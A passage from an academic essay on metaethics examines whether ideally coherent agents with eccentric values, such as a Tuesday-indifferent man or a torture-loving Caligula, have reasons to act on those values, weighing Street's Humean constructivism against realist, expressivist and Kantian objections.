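2. On Wednesday, the machine gives him moderate suffering.

Someone truly indifferent to future Tuesdays will choose the first option. If Indy chooses the second, he cares about suffering whenever it happens and was never indifferent to them. If he chooses the first, he no longer has the excuse that made him seem sane. Chappell concludes that real indifference to future Tuesdays seems as irrational as ever.

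This is a good objection to the way Street uses Indy. She wanted careful description to weaken the intuition that he is irrational, but the description does so only by removing the suffering. The objection doesn't threaten the claim that ideally coherent eccentrics are possible, though. Chappell has not found an inconsistency in the man who picks the first session, and his argument requires that there could be such a man. He relies on an intuition that the man's preference is irrational even though it is consistent and informed. It is a further question whether such intuitions can show that an eccentric is mistaken, and Caligula's case raises it more sharply.

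The experience machine creates an awkward case for Street's theory. Halfway through the Tuesday session, the man begs the operators to stop. He thinks he has a reason to make them stop, partly because he falsely believes it is Wednesday. Street's definition seems to require removing that belief. Without it, his settled view is that pain on a Tuesday doesn't matter, so he would have no reason to want the machine off.

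Street could say that the man's suffering already includes a judgment against what he is feeling, whatever day he thinks it is. Then his standpoint on the machine conflicts with the one he had when he chose, and he is again the man whose preferences change. If his suffering includes no such judgment, he begins to look like Indy. Chappell's man is supposed to mind the pain only because he has the date wrong, so he fits neither description, and it is not clear what Street should say about him.

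### Following a strange value to its end

The advice behind Street's treatment of Indy applies to all the eccentrics. One has to imagine the whole agent, with every consequence of the odd value worked out, rather than a familiar person with one disturbing trait. Someone who pictures a human being counting grass all day will probably picture loneliness, or a compulsion the man would be glad to lose. These would be evidence of other values that conflict with the counting, and a coherent grass-counter has no such conflicting values. In a passage Hopster quotes, Street expects an accurately imagined eccentric to resemble "an interesting visitor from another planet" more than a human being.

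The historical Caligula had a reputation for killing people on a whim. A coherent agent who wanted to maximize suffering would rarely do that, since the dead don't suffer. He would want his victims to live for a long time, so he might well pay for doctors and grain. He would know that people who learned what he wanted would try to stop him, so he might pass for a decent emperor for many years. He would also give up his own comforts for this aim. The real Caligula ruled for less than four years before his guards murdered him. Hopster thinks the real emperor was probably mistaken, by his own standards, in judging that he had reason to torture people.

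It also matters exactly what Caligula values. In Hopster's version, he judges that he has reason to torture people for fun, but with full imagination he can think of plenty of other things to do for fun. If he cares about fun, another pastime might serve him better, especially one that wouldn't make people want to kill him. His love of torture could then be corrected in the same way as Laura's taste for tuna. A Caligula who values other people's suffering for its own sake is harder to persuade, because no other pastime would be a substitute.

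Hopster also suggests that a coherent Caligula may not share humanity's evolutionary history, social practices or factual knowledge, because if he shared them, it would be implausible that his judgment survived scrutiny. The first two suggestions fit Street's picture of the visitor. The third can't be right, because the example stipulates that Caligula has all the relevant facts. If he loved torture only because he lacked some human knowledge, the case would count against the claim that information excludes no basic value. His difference from other people must come from the values he started with.

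The seventh lesson in Street's paper concerns the word "moral". Angra Mainyu, commenting on exapologist's *In Which My Metaethical Intuitions Have Finally Found a Home*, reports that Street asks readers to set aside their linguistic intuitions about strictly moral reasons, which may differ from what someone has reason to do overall. We can be certain that torture is immoral, and that the word "immoral" applies whoever the torturer is, without having settled whether a particular torturer has a reason to stop. Angra Mainyu finds it implausible that Caligula's moral badness depends on anyone's attitudes, and suggests that a constructivist might treat moral truths as independent of attitudes while denying that they always give people reasons.

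Street also explains why the eccentrics seem irrational, as Shemmer (2020) describes in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*. Nearly everybody cares about avoiding future agony and finds it hard to imagine circumstances in which they would have no reason to avoid it. People form intuitions by generalizing from their own experience, and they often generalize too far, so they conclude that every possible agent has the reason that they and everyone they know have. This explanation may be true, but a realist could answer that we would equally expect people to have this intuition if everybody had correctly noticed that agony is bad. The explanation makes the intuition weaker evidence for realism, but it doesn't show that the intuition is false.

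Another worry is that nobody can really imagine a mind so unlike their own, so descriptions of the eccentrics may be meaningless. Hopster doubts that people's intuitions about what such creatures have reason to do are worth much. But the claim that eccentrics are possible does not depend on these intuitions. It requires only that a set of aims and a set of facts fit together, which people can check as they would check a plot for holes. They can see that the emperor ought to pay for doctors without sharing any of his feelings. The eccentrics' strangeness does limit what they can show about actual people, whose values have a common origin.

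### Pain without minding it

The disvalue of agony is probably the best candidate for a value that every agent must have. It is hard even to describe a being that is in agony and does not mind. Shemmer reports that David Sobel thinks such a being is impossible by definition, because being in agony includes disliking what one feels, and disliking a feeling is a kind of desire that it stop.

"Pain", unlike "agony", does not seem to imply dislike. People with pain asymbolia, a rare condition that usually follows brain damage, report that they feel pain but that it doesn't bother them. Indy on a Tuesday is like them, and he is possible because he is not in agony. Street, who discussed pain at length in her 2006 paper, has a reason to welcome Sobel's definition. If a sensation counts as agony only when the person who has it dislikes it, then the badness of agony already depends on somebody's attitude,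 as an antirealist would expect.

The definition rules out anyone who is in agony and, at that moment, has nothing at all against it. It still allows a Caligula who hates his own agony but works to bring about everyone else's. It also allows Parfit's original man, who on Monday is unconcerned about Tuesday's agony but is horrified by it when Tuesday comes. Ruling out Parfit's man as well would require showing that the reasons a person will have tomorrow are already reasons today.

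Sobel tries to show this. He is a subjectivist, which here means he thinks all reasons come from what people desire or care about, but he does not think that only present desires count. His transfer principle says that if a person will later have a reason to get something, that person now has a reason to help bring it about. The man will have a reason on Tuesday to avoid the agony, so he already has a reason on Monday not to book it. Sobel compares this with the rule about means and ends, which also directs a person's existing concerns to where they can be effective, without creating new ones.

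Sobel defends the principle by saying that following it serves one's concerns. Shemmer objects that this assumes future concerns count now, which is what the principle was supposed to establish. Sobel also appeals to the fact that the person who will suffer is the same person who is deciding. Shemmer answers that, by that reasoning, past concerns should count too. But if a man once wanted a ditch in front of his house to keep out floods, and a hurricane has since destroyed the house, he has no reason to start digging. And the fact that a birthday ten years from now will be *his* birthday doesn't mean he should celebrate it today.

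Even when the principle covers only the future, it has strange results. Suppose a scholar is going to lose all her intellectual interests and devote herself to making money. She doesn't disapprove of that life, but she can't yet see its appeal. Under the transfer principle, she has a reason to start saving for it now. Shemmer adds that people differ enormously in how much weight they give to their own futures, and that few regard these differences as irrational. If future reasons deserved the same weight as present ones, almost everyone would be irrational.

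That last point might not trouble the Tuesday man's opponents much, since he gives some of his future no weight at all. But the circularity objection applies to his case. Someone who already agrees that future agony matters now will accept the transfer principle, but the Tuesday man won't.

Street thinks a future pain gives someone a reason now only if something they now value makes it relevant. That can be compassion for their future self or a general wish for future happiness. Shemmer thinks this approach still misses something in the way people deliberate. His example is a young mountaineer who jumps from rock to rock at the edge of a cliff without a rope. When the mountaineer is told that he could spend the rest of his life in a wheelchair, he replies that he couldn't care less. Many people would say that he has a strong reason to be careful, whatever he wants that afternoon.

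Shemmer tries to account for this while still deriving all reasons from present attitudes. He suggests that people can have policies about their future that work like constitutions. An ordinary policy of resisting temptation lasts only until a person reconsiders it, but a protected policy stays in force even then, because certain desires, such as the desire for the thrill of jumping, do not count as grounds for repealing it. Part of the justification is that people often misjudge what they care about. The mountaineer, for example, may care about his legs much more than he thinks. It therefore makes sense to guard against concerns that are only apparent.

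This is plausible for the mountaineer, but it doesn't obviously help with an eccentric, who by stipulation makes no mistakes about his own concerns. If the Tuesday man has looked hard and found no objection to next Tuesday's operation, he doesn't need to guard against a merely apparent indifference. Shemmer's account explains why a *human being* who claimed not to care about future Tuesdays would probably be wrong about himself, but it doesn't rule out Parfit's man.

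### Values with no apparent point

Foot's doubt about the hand-clasper rested on her argument that attitudes have to fit their objects, not on whether his values were consistent. A man can't be proud of the sky, for example, unless he somehow sees it as his own and as an achievement or advantage, perhaps because he thinks he made it. She thought people likewise can't call just anything good, since the word has to connect with some recognizable benefit or harm. Elizabeth Anscombe, her colleague at Oxford, had made a similar point in *Intention* (1957) about someone who says he wants a saucer of mud. Unless he can say what is desirable about having one, it is hard to understand what he means by "want".

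If Foot is right, the hand-clasper may not have a strange value. Perhaps he clasps his hands as a form of prayer, which would make his value a familiar one, or perhaps he can't help doing it, and it is closer to a twitch. If neither is true, Foot would say that nobody has yet described a person who thinks that hand-clasping is good.

Street's account of valuing suggests a different test. When the traveller judged that she had conclusive reason to get to Rome, she committed herself to taking the necessary means. The hand-clasper can do the same: he might set an alarm through the night, refuse an operation that would put his hands in plaster, and feel that he had let himself down when he overslept. He would be treating hand-clasping just as other people treat the things they value, even though he couldn't explain what was good about it. But Street says that she relies on intuitions about what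 is recognizably a case of valuing, and some people will not recognize this as one. Street can't simply tell them that they are wrong, so the hand-clasper supports the possibility claim less strongly than he first appears to.

The other eccentrics are less exposed to this objection. Parfit allowed that some desires for achievement may be irrational, such as wanting to stay down a cave longer than anyone else, but he did not find that desire unintelligible, and few people would. Cruelty is even easier to understand. The grass-counter enjoys what he does, and enjoyment is one of the most recognizable benefits, so even if Foot insisted that every value needs a point, she would have to accept that he is possible. If he knew all the facts about grass, mathematics and other people, he might choose a better lawn to count, but nothing in the description of the case implies that he would come to care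 about Anna's brother or Ben's nets.

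## Whether an ideally coherent Caligula is mistaken

It is harder to accept what Humean constructivism implies about Caligula than what it implies about a man who counts grass. The version of Caligula who values other people's suffering for its own sake is the counterexample in an argument that Hopster calls the relativity objection:

1. Caligula has no reason to torture people.
2. If Humean constructivism is true, Caligula does have a reason to torture people, because the judgment that he has one withstands scrutiny from his own standpoint.
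3. Therefore, Humean constructivism is false.

The argument is valid and Street accepts the second premise, so its soundness depends on the first. Gibbard defended that premise in his 1999 article, denying that perfect coherence would give Caligula a reason to torture. Michael Bratman, a philosopher of action whom Hopster quotes, finds it plausible that "our ordinary thinking about reasons for action supports Gibbard's denial". Bratman thinks this holds even if Caligula supports torture wholeheartedly and has no relevant false beliefs.

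A milder case shows the kind of thinking he has in mind. Kantymir (2016), in *Varieties of Objectivity*, describes an onlooker who sees a parent berating a child and wants the parent to stop. The onlooker would find it odd to think that the behaviour bothers her but may not be wrong for that parent.

### Immorality and reasons

The first premise is easy to confuse with the claim that Caligula acts immorally. Street can accept that claim and still leave open what Caligula has reason to do. A critic who wants to infer the first premise from it has to add that everyone has a decisive reason not to act immorally.

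Philippa Foot questioned this assumption in a 1972 paper by comparing morality with etiquette. A guest who eats soup with his fingers is rude even if he doesn't care about manners, but it doesn't follow that he has any reason to pick up a spoon. Perhaps moral rules also apply to everyone without giving everyone a reason to follow them.

Many people feel that morality has an authority that etiquette lacks. Kantymir points out that people feel guilty about moral failures in a way they don't about wearing stained clothes to work, and she argues that Street's view doesn't adequately explain the authority of moral claims. But the people who feel this guilt already care about morality. Street would expect them to find its demands inescapable, because those demands follow from values central to their standpoints. Their guilt doesn't show that the same demands give a reason to someone who has never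 had those values.

This reply weakens the first premise, but it leaves Street unable to give Caligula a reason to care that his acts are immoral. A critic who thinks that an immoral act is by definition one that everybody has reason to avoid will say that Street has kept the word "immoral" but dropped most of its meaning.

### Stopping him and blaming him

Almost everyone else has ample reason to stop Caligula. His victims want to live without pain, their families want them back, and most strangers care at least a little whether people are tortured. As Barros (2019) points out in *Constructing Ourselves as Moral Agents*, they are the ones who would be stopping him, so their values determine whether they have reason to do it. They need not give any weight to Caligula's reason to torture. Ben might leave Anna alone with her ten thousand dollars because he values people running their own lives,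 but few people value that enough to let an emperor torture people.

The point of blaming him is harder to explain. Bernard Williams thought that blame can give someone a reason to act differently that he didn't have before, if he wants the respect of the people blaming him. The coherent Caligula doesn't want anyone's respect, except perhaps as a means of finding more victims. Barros therefore turns to what Elinor Mason calls detached blame, in which people don't try to get through to the person they blame. P. F. Strawson described the attitude that goes with it: "though you may fight him, you cannot quarrel with him". People who condemn Caligula in this way show one another their commitment to their own values.

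Barros also suggests why this may seem unsatisfying. Much of arguing about values is looking for inconsistencies in what the other side says. People are used to finding some, but the example stipulates that Caligula has none. Some of the dissatisfaction might go away once people fully accepted this, though Barros doubts that all of it would.

None of this is enough for someone who accepts the first premise. As Hopster acknowledges, the objection is that Caligula himself is *mistaken*, and showing that other people may lock him up doesn't address that.

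### How much the intuition is worth

Hopster's doubts about intuitions concerning creatures this strange are less convincing here because the intuition doesn't depend on understanding Caligula. People may find his mind baffling, but they have a fair idea of what it is like to be his victim. If they object to torture because of the victim's agony, the strangeness of the torturer's mind doesn't obviously make their judgment less reliable.

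Hopster's point that the historical Caligula was probably incoherent could explain only some of the force of the intuition that an ideally coherent Caligula is mistaken. Anyone who pictures the real emperor is probably right to think he was mistaken, even on Street's theory, and may carry that verdict over to the imaginary one. But this can't explain why the intuition persists in philosophers who distinguish the imaginary Caligula from the real one, as Gibbard and Bratman do.

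Hopster also suggests that a constructivist could deny that the most extreme eccentrics are moral agents. Moral truths could then still bind every moral agent, because Caligula would not be one. This might be a sensible way to use the term "moral agent", since people don't usually call a shark immoral. But it doesn't give Caligula a reason to stop, and it makes it harder for Street to call his acts immoral.

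### Experiments on ordinary moral thought

Bratman's claim about ordinary thinking is partly about what people would say, and psychologists and philosophers have run experiments on related questions. Participants usually read statements, some moral and others about science, convention or personal taste. They then consider two people who disagree about a statement, and say whether at least one must be mistaken. Researchers treat "yes" as a sign that the participant thinks the matter is objective, and "both could be right" as a sign that they don't.

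Jennifer Wright and colleagues (2013) let participants decide which issues were moral. Hopster reports that most of them classified abortion in the first three months of pregnancy as a moral issue, but they treated it as objective in only 15 percent of cases. They also classified robbing a bank to pay for a holiday as a moral issue, and treated that as objective in 60 to 85 percent of cases. So people don't seem to think that every moral question has a single right answer. But some of the difference may come from tolerance or uncertainty, because a person can say that both sides might be right about abortion to avoid a fight. Torturing people for fun is surely more like robbing the bank than like having the abortion, so if anything, these figures support Bratman.

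The study by Hagop Sarkissian and colleagues (2011) is more helpful to Street. Participants read about acts such as a man killing his child because he finds the child unattractive. They then learned that a fellow student and another person disagreed about whether the act was wrong. Depending on the version, the other person was also a fellow student, a member of an isolated warrior tribe in the Amazon, or an alien. The aliens were eccentrics like the grass-counter, and cared mainly about increasing the number of pentagons in the universe. Hopster summarizes the results by calling people "cultural absolutists, but galactic relativists". Participants tended to agree that one of the two must be wrong when both came from their own culture. They were less inclined to agree when the second person came from the tribe, and less still when it was an alien.

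Justin Khoo and Joshua Knobe asked participants whether two speakers disagreed and, separately, whether at least one of them must be saying something incorrect. Earlier studies had treated these as one question. For some moral conflicts, people tended to say that the speakers disagreed but that neither had to be incorrect. Barros reports that in this study too, participants were more willing to say that neither had to be incorrect when the speakers were culturally further apart.

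Hopster thinks these results count against the claim that ordinary people would find a coherent Caligula mistaken, since he would be more like the alien than like a fellow student. That is a reasonable guess, but the experiments did not include such a case. Barros adds that a large minority of participants still insisted that one side had to be wrong. Participants were also judging a dispute between two others, and they might be more inclined to call an alien mistaken if it disagreed with *them*.

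The studies also do not directly test Street's theory, because Sarkissian and colleagues varied who was *judging* the act, while her theory concerns the standpoint of the person *acting*. A participant could think that an alien's moral judgments are correct by alien standards and still deny that a human murderer's values determine his reasons. Participants were also asked about right and wrong, which Street wants to keep separate from what someone has reason to do overall.

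Even a survey that asked directly about Caligula's reasons would only measure what people think. Hopster accepts that ordinary thinking about morality could be wrong, but holds that a theory that contradicts it has a heavier burden of proof. The results may slightly reduce Street's burden, but they are not evidence that she is right.

Widespread belief in disagreement without error wouldn't show that the idea makes sense either. Crispin Wright (2021), in *Alethic Pluralism, Deflationism and Faultless Disagreement*, describes it as one person accepting a claim and another rejecting it without either making any kind of mistake. He says most theorists have come to think it is incoherent. Hopster needs something like it when he suggests that we might disagree with Caligula about his moral reasons without thinking him mistaken. Street doesn't need it to explain the conflict over Caligula's overall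 reasons, because someone who accepts her theory and knows what Caligula values will agree with him that he has reason to torture, and will try to stop him anyway.

### Gibbard's alternative

Gibbard, like Street, is an antirealist, yet he says that Caligula has no reason to torture. He can say this because, as an expressivist, he interprets that claim differently. In *Thinking How to Live* (2003), he proposes that to judge that something is the thing to do is to plan to do it. People can also make plans for situations they will never be in, including other people's. Ben can ask himself what to do if he were Caligula, with Caligula's power, prisoners and tastes, and decide to let the prisoners go. When Ben says that Caligula has no reason to torture them, he is expressing this plan. Ben can admit that torture follows from everything Caligula values, and that Caligula has read his own values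 correctly, and still reject torturing the prisoners.

A plan is different from a prediction, so Ben can plan not to torture the prisoners if he is Caligula, even though he would torture them if he really were Caligula. Similarly, a man who knows that he always wants to drive home when he is drunk can still plan not to.

Steve Daskal thinks this won't work for the most extreme characters. Kurth (2014), in *Expressivism and Innocent Mistakes*, discusses Daskal's example of Mortis, a psychopath who prefers to murder people and trusts only the advice of an idealized version of himself, who is just as keen on murder. Daskal argues that anyone who plans for being Mortis has to use Mortis's preferences, and nothing in those preferences could reveal what is wrong with murder. So Gibbard has to conclude that, for Mortis, murder is the thing to do.

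Kurth considers replying that this confuses what we would do as Mortis with what to plan to do as Mortis. That seems to me the natural reply, but Kurth is unsure about it because Gibbard says little about how to plan for being someone so monstrous. He therefore grants Daskal's point and looks for the mistake elsewhere. People make plans together, so they need a view about whose judgment to trust. They can require an adviser to know the facts and have a cool head, but the coherent Caligula would meet both conditions. Gibbard therefore also requires a more or less normal mental constitution, which Mortis lacks. We can then say that murder makes sense given Mortis's preferences but that he is still mistaken about what to do. Kurth calls this an innocent mistake, like that of someone who books a terrible holiday on the advice of a person they had every reason to trust.

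Much here depends on what "normal" means. If it means statistically normal, then in a world with enough Caligulas, kind people would be the untrustworthy ones. Kurth notes that Gibbard leaves open whether the word always refers to what is normal in the actual world. Gibbard also admits that nobody can specify the right mental constitution without settling basic disputes about how to live "by fiat".

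The verdict that Caligula is mistaken is also weaker on Gibbard's view than on a realist's. A realist means that Caligula has missed something, whereas Gibbard's view doesn't require that there be anything for him to miss. Gibbard thinks we may take what he calls a parochial stance towards such a person and give his judgments no weight in our own deliberations. We can then say among ourselves that he is wrong. On Kurth's account, we couldn't say this to Caligula himself, because we would have nothing to offer him except pressure.

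Street concedes that the coherent Caligula "is not making a mistake", though she thinks she can still call him despicable. Kurth suggests that she concedes too much, and that she could treat him as innocently mistaken, as Gibbard treats Mortis. It is hard to see how she could, because on her theory Caligula's standpoint determines whether his judgment about his reasons is true. Ben may decide never to take Caligula's advice, but that doesn't make the judgment false.

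Street could get the result by making a judgment's truth depend on the standpoint of whoever is *assessing* it. Barros reports that Karl Schafer (2014) prefers a relativism of this kind, partly because of Caligula. "Caligula has reason to torture" would then be false when Ben assesses it and true when Caligula does. But the same change would affect the harmless eccentrics. If Ben thinks counting grass is a waste of a life, he could truly say that the woman who loves it has no reason to buy a calculator. Street's theory is attractive partly because it doesn't let other people's tastes settle a person's reasons.

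### Whether Street and Gibbard disagree about what to do

It is hard to find anyone who should act differently depending on whether Street or Gibbard is right. Given what Ben values, he should help stop Caligula on either view. Suppose Caligula asks him for advice about a new dungeon. If Ben accepts Street's theory, he will think Caligula has good reason to build it, but Ben himself has good reason to lie about that or to sabotage the plans. If he accepts Gibbard's, he can sincerely say that building it is not the thing to do, but Caligula will ignore him.

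Suppose someone offers Ben a pill that would turn him into a coherent Caligula. On Street's theory, he would have reason to torture people after taking it, while on Gibbard's he can plan now against torturing anyone even then. On both views, his current values are enough reason for him to refuse the pill and, if somebody slips it into his coffee, to ask his friends to lock him up before it takes effect.

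Street and Gibbard differ over what people can truly say about Caligula's reasons, but they agree that more facts and more consistency would not change what he values. On both views, then, idealization would not bring his values closer to Ben's.

### Looking back on one's former values

Jaeger (2015) describes a former member of the Ku Klux Klan who once judged that he had reason to discriminate against black people. His values have since changed completely. He now despises his former self and says that he was wrong about his reasons even then. Jaeger objects that Humean constructivism can't make sense of this judgment if nothing in the man's earlier standpoint counted against his racism. Unlike Caligula, the man is a recognizable human being, so nobody can dismiss intuitions about him as intuitions about an alien.

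Hopster replies that the story can be read in two ways. In the first, the young Klansman already had a reason to reject racism but had not recognized it. Perhaps he had false beliefs about black people, or cared about fairness but had never applied it to them. The older man is then right that his younger self was mistaken, and Street can agree. In the second, the young man would have kept his racism even with every fact, perfect coherence and a vivid imagination. Hopster finds it peculiar that the older man would criticize his former self for missing a reason he could not have found. He concludes that the older man is confused, or that the story doesn't make sense.

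The first version is probably closer to most real cases, since racist movements depend heavily on false claims about the people they despise. Hopster's treatment of the second is less convincing. The older man may be horrified that he was the kind of person whom no amount of good reasoning would have helped, rather than complaining that he reasoned badly. That horror is not confused.

Street could still accept the horror while rejecting the claim about reasons. The older man can call his younger self despicable, as she calls Caligula, and he has every reason to make amends to the people he harmed. But on her view he can't truly say that he had a reason at the time to leave the Klan. On Gibbard's account he can say it, because he would be expressing a plan to leave if he were in the young man's position.

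Suppose the change went the other way, and a generous young woman became a committed racist at fifty and looked back on her years of charity work as a foolish mistake. Few people would want a theory to imply that she is right just because her judgment came later. On Street's theory, she is wrong if the work really followed from what she valued when she did it. Jaeger's case seems to count against Street because most people approve of how the man changed. A critic who treats the two cases differently therefore needs a standard by which only one of the changes was an improvement. An expressivist will use his own values as the standard, while a realist will say that one of the changes brought the person closer to the truth.

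### Parfit's objection

Parfit, a realist, believed that people's reasons come from the things they care about or ought to care about, not from the caring itself. Kantymir gives Parfit's example of smoking, which is likely to shorten a person's life. That fact counts against smoking even for someone who doesn't mind dying young. On this view, what agony is like gives everyone a reason to prevent it, and Caligula has that reason whether or not anything in his standpoint reflects it.

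In *Responses* (2017), Parfit answers Julia Driver, who defends a form of Humean constructivism. She suggests that pain is bad only because of how people respond to it, and that calling agony bad without explaining why would be arbitrary. Parfit replies that we should expect the most basic truths to have no further explanation. We may be unable to explain why a statement can't be both wholly true and wholly false, but we don't doubt it for that reason. Of cruelty, he writes, "I don't see how torturing people for fun could fail to be wrong". He admits he had not discussed Driver's kind of constructivism in *On What Matters*, partly because he knew too little about it.

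The remark about torture reports a conviction about wrongness, which Street need not dispute. Parfit also needs the claim that the wrongness of torture, or the agony itself, gives everyone a reason, and that claim is the first premise of the argument against Street.

Parfit suspected that philosophers who derive reasons from a person's motives *mean* something else by "reason". If so, he could accept everything Street says about Caligula, since he doesn't deny that torture would promote what Caligula values. Street resisted this reading in her chapter for *Does Anything Really Matter?* (2017), a collection of essays on Parfit's work edited by Peter Singer. According to Sepielli's review of the book, Street asks Parfit to treat the view as a substantive claim about reasons and not as a definition of the word, and Sepielli thinks she is right to. On that reading, both philosophers are talking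 about considerations that count in favour of an act, and Street thinks that something counts in favour of Caligula's torturing people, while Parfit thinks that nothing does.

Parfit found it disturbing that philosophers he admired could reject his view. In the third volume of *On What Matters* (2017), he tried to show that some of these disagreements were shallower than they looked. He engaged with Street on where reasons come from but concentrated on Gibbard and Peter Railton, with whom he thought he had nearly reached agreement. Parfit and Gibbard would use many of the same words about Caligula, since both would say that Caligula has no reason to torture and that he gets things wrong. A review of *On What Matters, Volume III* questions how deep the agreement goes, because on the view they seem to share, it is unclear what part the world plays in determining whether a normative judgment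 is correct.

A population of only Caligulas would be a harder test. Parfit would say that all of them were mistaken, and that they would be mistaken even if nobody else had ever existed to think so. Gibbard could also say that they were mistaken, but he would be judging them by his own plans, which none of them shared. Street would say that they had made no mistake. Nearly every human being would side with Parfit or Gibbard in condemning what these creatures do to one another. Parfit needs that reaction to be more than a fact about human beings, and Street's evolutionary argument is meant to show that he has no good reason to think it is.

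## Whether reason or independent moral truth would unite idealized agents

So far, Caligula has kept his love of torture even after all his factual errors and inconsistencies were corrected. Kantian constructivists think this is impossible because, in their view, valuing anything commits a person to valuing other people. Realists can hope instead that, if agony is bad whatever anyone values, enough clear thinking would perhaps lead Caligula to that truth, as it might lead him to a truth of arithmetic. If either idea worked for every possible agent, the possibility claim would be false, and Anna and Ben would probably have much less to disagree about.

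### Korsgaard's argument

Korsgaard (1992), in *The Sources of Normativity*, starts from the experience of making up one's mind. Her argument has roughly six steps.

1. A human being can step back from a desire and ask whether it is really a reason to act. While she is asking, the desire cannot decide for her, so she needs a reason.
2. She finds reasons in her practical identities, the descriptions under which she values herself and finds her life worth living. Anna has a reason to pay the college fees because she thinks of herself as a sister.
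3. She could give up any particular identity. But if she gave up all of them, she would have no reasons and could not act, so she must have some.
4. This need does not come from being a sister or a nurse. It comes from being human, which here means being a reflective animal that has to have reasons in order to act.
5. So if she treats any of her identities as a source of reasons, she must also value her own humanity, on which they all depend.
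6. Reasons are public, in the sense that one person's reasons can make claims on others. So she must treat other people's humanity as a source of reasons too.

Korsgaard calls the argument for valuing one's own humanity a transcendental argument. Such an argument begins with something nobody can avoid, here acting for reasons. It then identifies a condition that makes this possible and concludes that everyone must accept that condition. If all six steps work, Caligula's treatment of his prisoners conflicts with a value he needs in order to have any projects.

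The first five steps concern only a person's own humanity, as Korsgaard acknowledges. Kant thought that anyone who acts for reasons must act on principles they could will everyone to follow, and that duties to other people come from this requirement. Korsgaard adds the sixth step because she thinks more is needed, since an egoist also acts on a principle, which is always to promote his own interests.

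To support it, she draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that there can't be a language that only one person could understand. She thinks that people can share reasons, just as they can share meanings. In one of her examples, a man torments a stranger, who asks how he would like it if someone did that to him. The man realizes that he would resent it as well as dislike it. He would think that his tormentor had a reason to stop simply because he, the victim, was a person. But the stranger is a person too, so the man has the same reason to stop now.

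This is a good description of how most people would react, but a coherent Caligula could answer differently. He would hate being tortured and would do anything to stop it, but he could consistently think that a torturer who shared his tastes had no reason to let him go. To rule him out, Korsgaard needs to show that nobody can treat their reasons as theirs alone, and the example doesn't show this.

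The fifth step is also controversial, because it seems to assume that whatever makes all value possible must itself be valuable. The Earth's atmosphere makes it possible for people to value things, yet nobody has to value it for its own sake. In the later paper *Valuing Our Humanity*, Korsgaard says that she no longer needs that principle. On her revised view, valuing people means treating what they choose as worth pursuing, and everyone already does this with their own choices. This makes the step easier to accept, but it also establishes less, since Caligula values his own humanity in this sense whenever he treats torturing someone as worth doing.

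*A Reconstruction of Korsgaard on Autonomy's Objective Value* offers a stronger reading, on which everyone values being a potential citizen in a kingdom of ends, Kant's term for a community whose members all treat one another as ends in themselves. A citizen has fellow citizens, so this identity already includes a concern for others. But it is then much less obvious that an agent needs this identity in order to act.

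### Street's dilemma for Kantians

In *Coming to Terms with Contingency* (2012), Street rejects Korsgaard's argument before the step that extends it to other people. Korsgaard imagines someone stepping back from all her identities and asking why any of them should give her reasons, and offers the value of humanity as the answer. Street thinks this question makes no sense once a person has set aside everything she values. Anna can ask whether being a sister gives her reasons because she can judge the matter by her other values. If she suspends those too, she has nothing left to judge by, and her question is like asking whether a building is taller without saying what it is taller than. As Bagnoli reports, Street thinks Korsgaard here forgets a central point of constructivism, that there are no facts about reasons except from the standpoint of someone "already taking things to be reasons".

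Street then presents a dilemma for all Kantian constructivists, who want to establish claims such as "if you are an agent, you must value your humanity". The word "must" has two possible readings. It could mean that every agent has a reason to value their humanity, whatever their standpoint implies, but that would be an independent normative truth, which constructivists deny exists. Or it could express a conceptual truth, like "to be a parent, you must have a child". A childless man isn't a parent, but that doesn't mean he is failing to do something he has reason to do. Similarly, on this reading, someone who doesn't value their humanity fails to count as an agent, rather than being an agent who has made a mistake.

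David Enoch, a realist, has a better-known objection to views like Korsgaard's. He imagines a "shmagent", who agrees that agents must value their humanity but asks why he should be an agent and not something very similar that lacks this commitment. Street can't use this objection, because her theory derives reasons from the standpoints of people who already value things and gives no one a reason to start valuing. She objects instead to the claim that if something is necessary for being an agent, the agent therefore has reason to value it.

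The dilemma seems too quick, given how Street argues elsewhere. In the Rome case, she starts from a conceptual truth about what it is to judge that one has conclusive reason to do something, and ends with a reason to board a plane that the traveller has never thought about. So conceptual truths about valuing can help to produce reasons for someone who already values something. If valuing anything involved valuing humanity, people could presumably be committed to valuing humanity without noticing, as the traveller is committed to boarding the plane. The question is whether valuing anything does involve valuing humanity.

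### Means that every end requires

Some Kantians, following Alan Gewirth's *Reason and Morality* (1978), answer Street using the rule about means and ends, which she accepts. Most reasons to take a means depend on having a particular end, so only someone who wants to get to Rome has a reason to board the plane. But some means are necessary for any end a person might pursue. Nobody can count grass, buy nets or torture a prisoner without being alive and having some freedom of action. So everyone who acts has a reason to want life and some freedom, whatever else they value. These reasons are instrumental, but they are also categorical, meaning that they do not depend on any particular desire.

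On this view, Street overlooked a third reading of "must", in which the word expresses what the rule requires of anyone who has things to do. She needs the rule for her own account of the traveller's reasons, but if she accepts it, she has to admit that some reasons follow from every agent's standpoint.

This reply seems to answer the dilemma, but it does little to make agents' values agree. A man who wants only to die has a reason to stay alive just long enough to kill himself. Caligula already has good reason to protect his own life and freedom, and he will torture more people if he does. Needing the same things can even set people against each other. Kant himself illustrated this with a story about Francis I of France, who said that he and the Emperor Charles V wanted the same thing, because both wanted Milan.

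Gewirth therefore adds an argument about other people. If Caligula must claim life and freedom simply because he is an agent, then being an agent is enough to justify the claim, and he has to grant the same claim to his prisoners. But Caligula can agree only that every agent, including a prisoner trying to escape, has reason to protect *their own* life and freedom, and still keep the prisoner locked up. To conclude that Caligula has a reason to protect the prisoner, Gewirth needs something like Korsgaard's claim that reasons are public.

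Bagnoli made a different Kantian reply in 2019. She argues that Street's formal version of Humean constructivism can't make sense of ethical judgments that are meant to have authority over everyone. People who call torture wrong seem to mean that it is wrong for everyone, including those whose values don't rule it out. She is right that many moral judgments are meant this way, but they could lack that authority. A Kantian still has to show that something gives it to them.

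Some Humeans want to justify more of this authority than Street does. Julia Driver thinks that certain reasons apply to all social beings, because such beings need to understand each other when they discuss morality. They can't do that if each speaks only from their own point of view, so they have to adopt a more general one, as Hume thought. Bagnoli objects that this approach recognizes the claim to universal authority without fully justifying it. The approach also seems unlikely to persuade a coherent Caligula. He would need to understand moral talk to pass for a decent emperor, but he could learn it without coming to share the values it expresses.

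### What people share without its being part of reason

Kantians base a person's reasons on the capacity for practical reasoning that every agent has, while Street bases them on the person's particular values. Walden (2018), in *Practical Reason Not as Such*, argues that other features of people also help to determine their reasons. He imagines Igor, a man raised in a culture of honour, who challenges another man to a duel for insulting him.

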